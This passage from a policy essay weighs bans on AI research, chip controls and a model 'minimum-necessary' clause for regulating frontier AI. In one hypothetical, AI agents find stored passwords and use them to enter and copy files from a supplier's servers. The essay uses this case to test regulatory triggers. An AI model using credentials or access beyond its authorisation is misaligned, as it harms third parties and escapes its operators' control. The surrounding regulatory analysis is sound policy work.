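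*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most valuable innovations save more computation as models grow. The researchers retrained small models with and without various improvements and estimated how much computation each one saved. Most saved little. Two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The paper concludes that limits on computing "may substantially slow" algorithmic progress.

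These two findings are compatible, because inventing a method can take little computation even if proving its full value takes a lot. In the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, transformers already needed 8 to 29 times less computation than the older design, which a researcher with a few chips would have noticed. Only a much larger computing budget would have revealed the roughly 350-fold saving that they estimate for 2023. The better balance between model size and data was harder to spot at small scale, but it reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of four.

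Their evidence gives limited support to chip controls as loose as those in the draft agreement. The computing budget behind their 2023 estimate was 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about one seventy-seventh of the level at which the agreement would ban training. Scientists working below that level could still have found and used both innovations, unless the officials approving their training runs stopped them. The estimate also extrapolates from very small models and leaves out the reasoning methods that developers have adopted since.

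### Checking that scientists comply

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 measures that governments could use to verify a research ban. Scher, who also co-wrote the agreement, leaves open which research the ban should include. To find secret projects, governments would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and might also interview researchers, search premises or run sting operations. Organisations with the skills to break the ban, including today's AI companies, would accept closer supervision. They might have resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, and AI systems that scan their code for banned experiments.

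These organisations and their researchers might also have to register their plans in advance and submit their results before publication. In 1982 Corson's panel also proposed letting officials see some manuscripts, but it would have left the university free to publish. Under the draft agreement, a paper found to contain prohibited research could not be published. In the United States this would face legal limits on prior restraint, as Scher himself, together with Mark, had argued two months before the draft appeared. Computer scientists often work semi-publicly, for example by sharing code as they write it, and Scher accepts that this would have to change in high-risk fields.

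He puts the number of people who matter to frontier research in the thousands or tens of thousands, and guesses that a ban would cut their total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. Much of the fall would come from people obeying the law, fearing punishment or losing their funding. For most laws that control dangerous research, a chilling effect is unwanted, but this ban would depend on it for much of its impact. The effect would be hard to confine to banned topics, because research on making models safer often involves training them in new ways, and cautious scientists might drop some of that as well.

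Scher warns that governments could misuse these measures for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and is unsure how easy verification would be. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s worldwide. The agreement also acknowledges that tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government. It responds that without a halt, one to ten people might control a superintelligence. That response compares the ban with an unregulated race, but a test of necessity would also compare it with milder regulation.

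### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development, as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter soon had 1,224 signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* in the newsletter thezvi. The signatories worry that AI systems will soon do most AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. They want the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

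The letter concerns research that AI systems carry out, which for now takes place mainly inside a few companies. It doesn't target small projects, such as a professor testing an idea on eight chips, and it names no subject that scientists should avoid. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The letter asks for international action because of competition between laboratories. No single laboratory can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

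Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter for "softpedaling" the danger. He doubts that the security measures and oversight it mentions would help once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. The letter's vagueness helped attract signatures, but it leaves open how restrictive the tools would be. Barnett argues that a government needs largely the same equipment and inspections to slow AI development as to halt it. People who support the letter as a mild alternative could therefore end up with much of the agreement's monitoring, but not its ban on research.

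### Whether a research ban is necessary

The case for a ban is strongest if governments need a long halt. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. A government can loosen a ban that proves too strict, but it is almost impossible to make a published method secret again. Like Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" in the *Progressive* case, this argument could justify almost any ban.

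Milder measures could still cover most of the danger if it came from large companies automating their own research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, propose several in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Companies would report how much of their research AI systems do, and outside evaluators might test a system before the company used it internally. Governments could make further development conditional on adequate safeguards, limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and prepare to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Chan and colleagues don't claim that these measures would be enough, and they warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except one it favours.

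The draft agreement itself contains another milder measure, under which inspectors would check that permitted training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods. Scientists could still study and publish a new method, but nobody could use it in a large monitored run until inspectors approved it. On its own, this rule would interfere with far less research than Article VIII. It would not stop someone from using a published method on hidden chips, so its value depends on how much someone could achieve with a small secret cluster.

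Whether a research ban is needed in addition to chip limits depends partly on whether extra researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get opposite answers from two reasonable models. In the first, researchers can largely replace computing power, so progress could continue despite chip limits. The second includes experiments that must grow along with the largest AI models, and in it extra researchers hardly help without more chips. If the second model is right, a separate research ban would be much harder to justify.

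Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. If that share approached 100 per cent, interviewing and tracking scientists would achieve much less, as Barnett acknowledges. Controls on data centres would then matter more, although a finished model that could do research might need only a few chips to run. A research ban is therefore most useful before AI systems can replace the scientists it restricts.

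The two sides also disagree about how much time safety requires. Chip limits alone might be enough for a pause of a few months, but a halt of several decades would probably fail if algorithms kept improving. Evidence about computing could show how soon chip limits would stop working, though it can't settle how long a halt should be. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. A government could require those figures without restricting research.

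## Whether a minimum-necessary clause would work for frontier AI

A legislature that rejected a ban on AI research could still let a regulator restrict frontier models, and limit that power with a minimum-necessary clause. The nuclear law's wording would do little on its own, but combining it with provisions from the other laws could produce a stronger clause. That clause would protect universities and papers well, but it would work less well for open-weight releases, because nobody can undo a mistaken decision to allow one.

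### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration. It isn't taken from any bill, and several of its numbers are arbitrary.

1. This law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Every two years the regulator may raise or lower that threshold for future training runs.
2. A covered model must not materially increase anyone's ability to cause severe harm, beyond what publicly available tools allow. Severe harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident or a linked series. The developer must also keep its AI agents within the computer systems it has permission to use.
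3. The regulator may restrict a covered model only after finding in writing, from stated evidence, that the developer is breaching this standard or is about to.
4. Among the measures that would meet the standard, the regulator must choose the one that least burdens research and lawful use. It must list the milder measures it rejected and explain why.
5. The regulator bears the burden of proof, even when a developer asks it to lift a restriction.
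6. A court decides for itself whether a milder measure would have been adequate. In an emergency the regulator may act first, but its order lapses after 72 hours unless it asks a court to extend it.
7. Every restriction lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new finding on current facts.
8. Nobody needs permission to share or publish research, including methods and code. The only exception is for the weights of a covered model. The developer must give 30 days' notice before publishing them, and the regulator may block publication under the rules above.

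The compute threshold, the amounts of harm and the 90-day limit come from the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The 72-hour limit comes from *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) outlines a federal law. The duty to choose the mildest measure is the least-restrictive-means requirement, which the bill's emergency power lacks.

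### A university training run

The university that trains a model on 500 chips for 90 days uses about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold, so it has nothing to file and the regulator can't restrict the model, even if an official suspects it is dangerous. The university also doesn't have to argue about what is necessary, which would take lawyers it may not have.

The threshold may change. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover equally capable models, and after two reviews the same run would be borderline.

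ARI also wants the regulator to adjust the threshold, but its rules would cover only developers that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would exempt the university, whose training run costs about $2.2 million, along with anyone else who trained an equally capable model that cheaply, however careless they were. The model clause has no spending test because it would burden covered developers less than ARI's plan. A covered university would have to control its agents and give notice before publishing weights, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit. Some academics would probably still keep their models just below the threshold.

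The clause leaves unclear whether a university has "trained" a covered model when it retrains a company's open-weight model, which is a common case. Counting only the computation the university adds would protect nearly all academic work, but it would also exempt people who remove a model's safeguards, because that takes very little computation.

### A paper on cheaper training

Suppose three academics find a way to train language models with a tenth of the usual computation and write a paper with working code. They can publish it immediately, and the regulator can't ask to see it first.

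They can also discuss it before publication, which British researchers can't always do across borders. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, had organised the academic campaign for section 8 of the British export law. He explained why such discussion matters in *The Export Control Act and Scientific Research* (2006), a note for the British technology-policy group FIPR. He feared that licensing would confine collaboration to large, formal projects, because nobody with a new idea would wait six months for officials to approve a conversation about it. An exclusion that began at publication would not have met his concern.

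The paper could still make the law less effective. A model that used to take 10^26 FLOP to train would now take 10^25, so a developer could train it without being covered by the law until the next review, up to two years later. Letting the regulator lower the threshold early, after a few months' notice, would shorten that gap, but it would not help against someone training in secret.

Scher and colleagues, who want to ban such research, would probably see this as the clause's main failure. They have a strong case if safety requires a halt of several decades. If most of the danger comes from a few large companies, a regulator can deal with the models those companies build without restricting the paper.

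The clause doesn't mention papers that contain instructions for a weapon. Existing law on Restricted Data and prior restraint would still apply to them.

### An open-weight release close to the frontier

Suppose a company trains a covered model and gives notice on March 1 that it will publish the weights. The regulator's testers remove the safeguards and find that the model can break into company networks that no open model can break into. On March 31 the regulator may block the release with an order that lasts until June 29.

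First it has to consider milder measures. The company could retrain the model without the material that taught it to hack, give vetted scientists access through its own servers, or wait while software makers fix the flaws the model has found. Access through servers wouldn't suit every scientist, since some need to examine or retrain the weights, but it would interfere less than keeping the model from everyone.

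The regulator can't block a model, however large, that is no more dangerous than models people can already download. If the best open models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, the regulator could renew the order once or twice before a comparable open model appeared, and would then have to let the company publish. Corson's panel reached the same conclusion about Soviet access to technology in 1982, when it opposed controls on anything a foreign laboratory could supply. But under this rule, once any developer in the world releases a model openly, however carelessly, the regulator can't stop others from publishing comparable ones.

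A series of small steps could also defeat the standard. Suppose the regulator treats a 20 per cent improvement in hacking ability as material, and each new open model is 10 per cent better than the last. No single release breaches the standard, yet after eight releases the ability has more than doubled. The regulator could instead compare each model with what was public a year earlier, but it would then sometimes block a model that added little to what people already had, and that restriction would be hard to call necessary.

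The notice period is essential because a court can't recall weights once they are released. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report. But the developer may publish the report "before or when" it releases the model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, so officials might learn of a release only as it happened. Whether the notice rule would survive a First Amendment challenge depends partly on whether weights count as speech. The short deadlines and independent review would help the government defend the rule.

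### Agents that leave their authorised scope

Suppose a company uses AI agents inside a closed network to improve its software. Some agents find stored passwords and use them to log in to a supplier's servers, where they copy files but damage nothing.

The regulator could act at once, because the agents have entered systems the company had no permission to use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report the loss of control, but the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Even after the Hugging Face intrusion, that risk could be hard to show for a breach that hurt nobody.

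A lower trigger could let officials shut down a company over a minor incident, but the duty to choose the mildest measure reduces that danger. In this case the regulator could order the company to cut the agents' outside connections and change the passwords, and the research could continue offline. The regulator couldn't suspend the model for customers whose use had nothing to do with the breach.

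The government can choose a narrow measure only if the company can carry it out. In June 2026, Anthropic responded to an order about foreign nationals by cutting off access for everyone. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, as Ted Lieu's office explains in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A minimum-necessary clause needs a similar duty to maintain the ability to carry out narrow measures.

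The word "permission" is unclear here. An agent might ignore a website's terms of use, or a supplier's contract might be vague about automated access. The regulator would also depend on the company's own records to learn what the agents did.

### Judging necessity when nobody can measure the risk

A regulator can't reliably pick the mildest adequate measure without knowing how much danger a model adds. For a research reactor, engineers can calculate the radiation dose someone outside would get from an accident, and the NRC can compare it with a limit of 1 rem. The danger from an AI model has no comparable unit. A test may show that a model answers questions about viruses as well as an expert does, but it doesn't show how much more likely the model makes an attack.

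The clause can't remove this uncertainty, but it means that the regulator loses when the evidence is unclear. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI would instead have further development or deployment stop until they resolved the dispute. This is reasonable for a step that nobody can reverse, and the 30 days' notice for weights is a small version of it. It is harder to justify for a model that a company runs on its servers and can change or withdraw the next day.

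In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock reject both leaving safety to the market and strict precautionary regulation. They object that the precautionary principle gives little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. They want governments to prepare to regulate by collecting information, protecting whistleblowers, learning to test models, and writing definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect these measures to place "only negligible burdens" on AI companies and to be funded mainly by taxpayers. That is probably true of whistleblower protection, but less so of the compulsory pre-release testing they also suggest, which could delay a product.

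Their approach exposes the most serious omission in the model clause. The regulator has to prove its case, but companies hold most of the evidence and the clause gives the regulator no power to demand it. A legislature should let officials ask for information on much weaker grounds than they need to restrict a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order an extra outside assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example to check a significant change in risk.

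### Acting in an emergency

Comparing alternatives takes time, and AI agents could do great harm within hours. The model clause therefore lets the regulator order a full suspension first and justify it later. The emergency order can last three days without court involvement, compared with up to 45 days under the FRONTIER Act.

ARI proposes that an order should stay in force while a court considers an extension, but lapse after a fixed period if the court hasn't ruled. The government would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In American law, substantial evidence means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. A regulator could probably gather that evidence in a few days if it had already tested the model, but could hardly do so if it was seeing the model for the first time.

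Preparation would also improve the first decision. The regulator could publish a list of emergency measures in order of severity, such as cutting agents' internet access, blocking one kind of request, limiting use to verified customers, and suspending the model. An official with an hour to decide could then go down the list instead of inventing a response.

Officials could issue one 72-hour order after another, so the model clause would need the FRONTIER Act's rule against repeating a provisional order on the same facts.

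### A regulator that does too little

The word "minimum" might make a regulator timid. A company that thinks a restriction is excessive can sue, while people who might die in an attack usually can't sue over one that the regulator never imposed. Officials who want to avoid losing in court would learn to choose measures that are too weak.

The clause doesn't let a regulator choose a measure that fails to meet the safety standard, however mild the measure is, but this limit works only if someone checks that the regulator follows it. A legislature could let outside evaluators and state attorneys general ask a court to order the regulator to act. The FRONTIER Act goes part of the way by requiring an outside assessor to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce, but the Secretary may still decide to do nothing.

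The safety standard matters more than the duty to choose mild measures, and companies would like to set it themselves. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. It also argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This second claim is too broad, at least for the largest companies under the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, notes that outside assessors would judge whether very large developers' safety practices were adequate, while auditors would check only that large developers followed their chosen framework.

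ARI wants federal standards that can never fall below a level already set. This is mostly compatible with minimum-necessary regulation, because ARI's plan would let officials relax a technical requirement when safety science improved, provided that the public was no less safe. A minimum-necessary standard is also meant to maintain a fixed level of safety with lighter requirements as they become possible.

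A rule that safety margins may never fall is a problem when the existing level is a mistake. The NRC took three decades to correct an overly strict accident test for research reactors, and such a rule could have made the correction illegal. ARI's plan does offer a way out, since the whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### What *Loper Bright* changes

A minimum-necessary clause may achieve little if the agency it limits judges its own compliance. Section 104 of the Atomic Energy Act limits regulation of research reactors to the minimum "the Commission finds" sufficient, yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recorded that its own commissioners were concerned about how burdensome licence renewal had become.

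The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) gives courts more control over minimum-necessary clauses, though less than it may appear. Since 1984, under a precedent called *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law even when they thought another reading was better. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on court review of federal agencies, requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

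A university challenging an NRC rule could therefore ask a judge to decide what "minimum amount" means. It might argue that the words require the Commission to compare several sets of rules and adopt the lightest. The judge must now choose the best reading, whereas under *Chevron* the judge would have had to accept the Commission's reading if it was reasonable.

Congress, however, left it to the Commission to find whether a particular rule exceeds the minimum. The Supreme Court told judges to respect such grants of discretion, enforce their outer limits and check that the agency reasoned properly. One of its examples is a law that tells the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power plants if the agency's head "finds such regulation is appropriate and necessary", which is close to the wording of section 104. Judges must still defer to agencies on facts and policy. The university would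 probably win if the Commission had ignored lighter rules altogether, but would probably lose if the Commission had considered them and given a sensible reason for rejecting them.

Even a phrase that gives an agency discretion can restrain it. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency under the power-plant law because the agency had refused to consider cost when it decided that regulation was appropriate.

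*Loper Bright* would have similar effects on the FRONTIER Act. A judge could decide whether an "impending" catastrophic risk includes a disaster that is years away, because that is a question of what the word means. The judge would defer much more to the Secretary on whether a particular model poses that risk. *Loper Bright* would help little against a measure like the June 2026 export order, because decisions under the main export statute aren't subject to that kind of court review. It has no effect in Britain, where the *Export Control Act 2002* lets the Secretary of State decide what is necessary.

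An AI law can avoid much of the problem by leaving out "as the regulator finds" and requiring courts to decide whether a milder measure would have been adequate. Judges would then have to weigh technical forecasts, which is harder than reading a statute, and might need their own expert advisers. Judges might still defer to officials once the government mentioned national security.

Officials could still get around the clause by asking a company to restrict a model instead of ordering it to. ARI says that in June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily, and that this request and the restrictions on Anthropic's models together created "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The FRONTIER Act's bar on using other powers covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might include a request a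 company felt unable to refuse, but a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to sue.

### How far the nuclear and pathogen cases carry over

Some supporters of light, central regulation treat nuclear law as a model for AI. Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, do so in *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), published in The National Interest. They argue that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 helped America lead in nuclear technology by letting private companies operate under a single federal regulator, and that AI needs similarly clear federal rules.

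The history supports centralised regulation more than minimal regulation. Commercial reactors operated under one regulator, but no minimum-regulation rule has covered new plants since 1970. Having a single regulator also doesn't guarantee clear rules. When Columbia University sought a reactor licence, it had no written safety standard to meet.

Nuclear controls carry over best to computing hardware. Large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power, so officials can find and inspect those buildings much as they inspect reactors. A regulator could also look for the mildest sufficient measure case by case, because there are few organisations to oversee. The NRC oversees 31 operating research reactors, and fewer companies than that train models above 10^26 FLOP.

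Model weights are more like microbes than reactor fuel, because a thief can make more of them without leaving a gap in the stock. Weights are also easier to copy than bacteria are to grow. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. The copy works just as the original does and needs chips to run, but no laboratory. The National Research Council's advice on living pathogens, to control who has access instead of counting vials, therefore suits weights well, but only until they are made public.

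The nuclear and biological precedents don't help much in deciding how to regulate AI methods. Nuclear regulators can leave reactor physics in textbooks because a reader would still need uranium to use it, and a biologist who reads about a dangerous virus still has to make it. A reader of an AI paper needs only chips, which companies rent out by the hour, and each improvement in training reduces the number of chips needed.

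Frontier AI also changes faster than reactors do. When the NRC decided that most reactor licences need never expire, it relied on decades of experience with designs that hardly changed. A leading AI model may be out of date within a year, so a regulator will often have to judge what is necessary before it has much experience of the model. It will sometimes restrict too much and sometimes too little, which is a good reason to make restrictions lapse after 90 days instead of the 20 years that a renewed reactor licence used to last.
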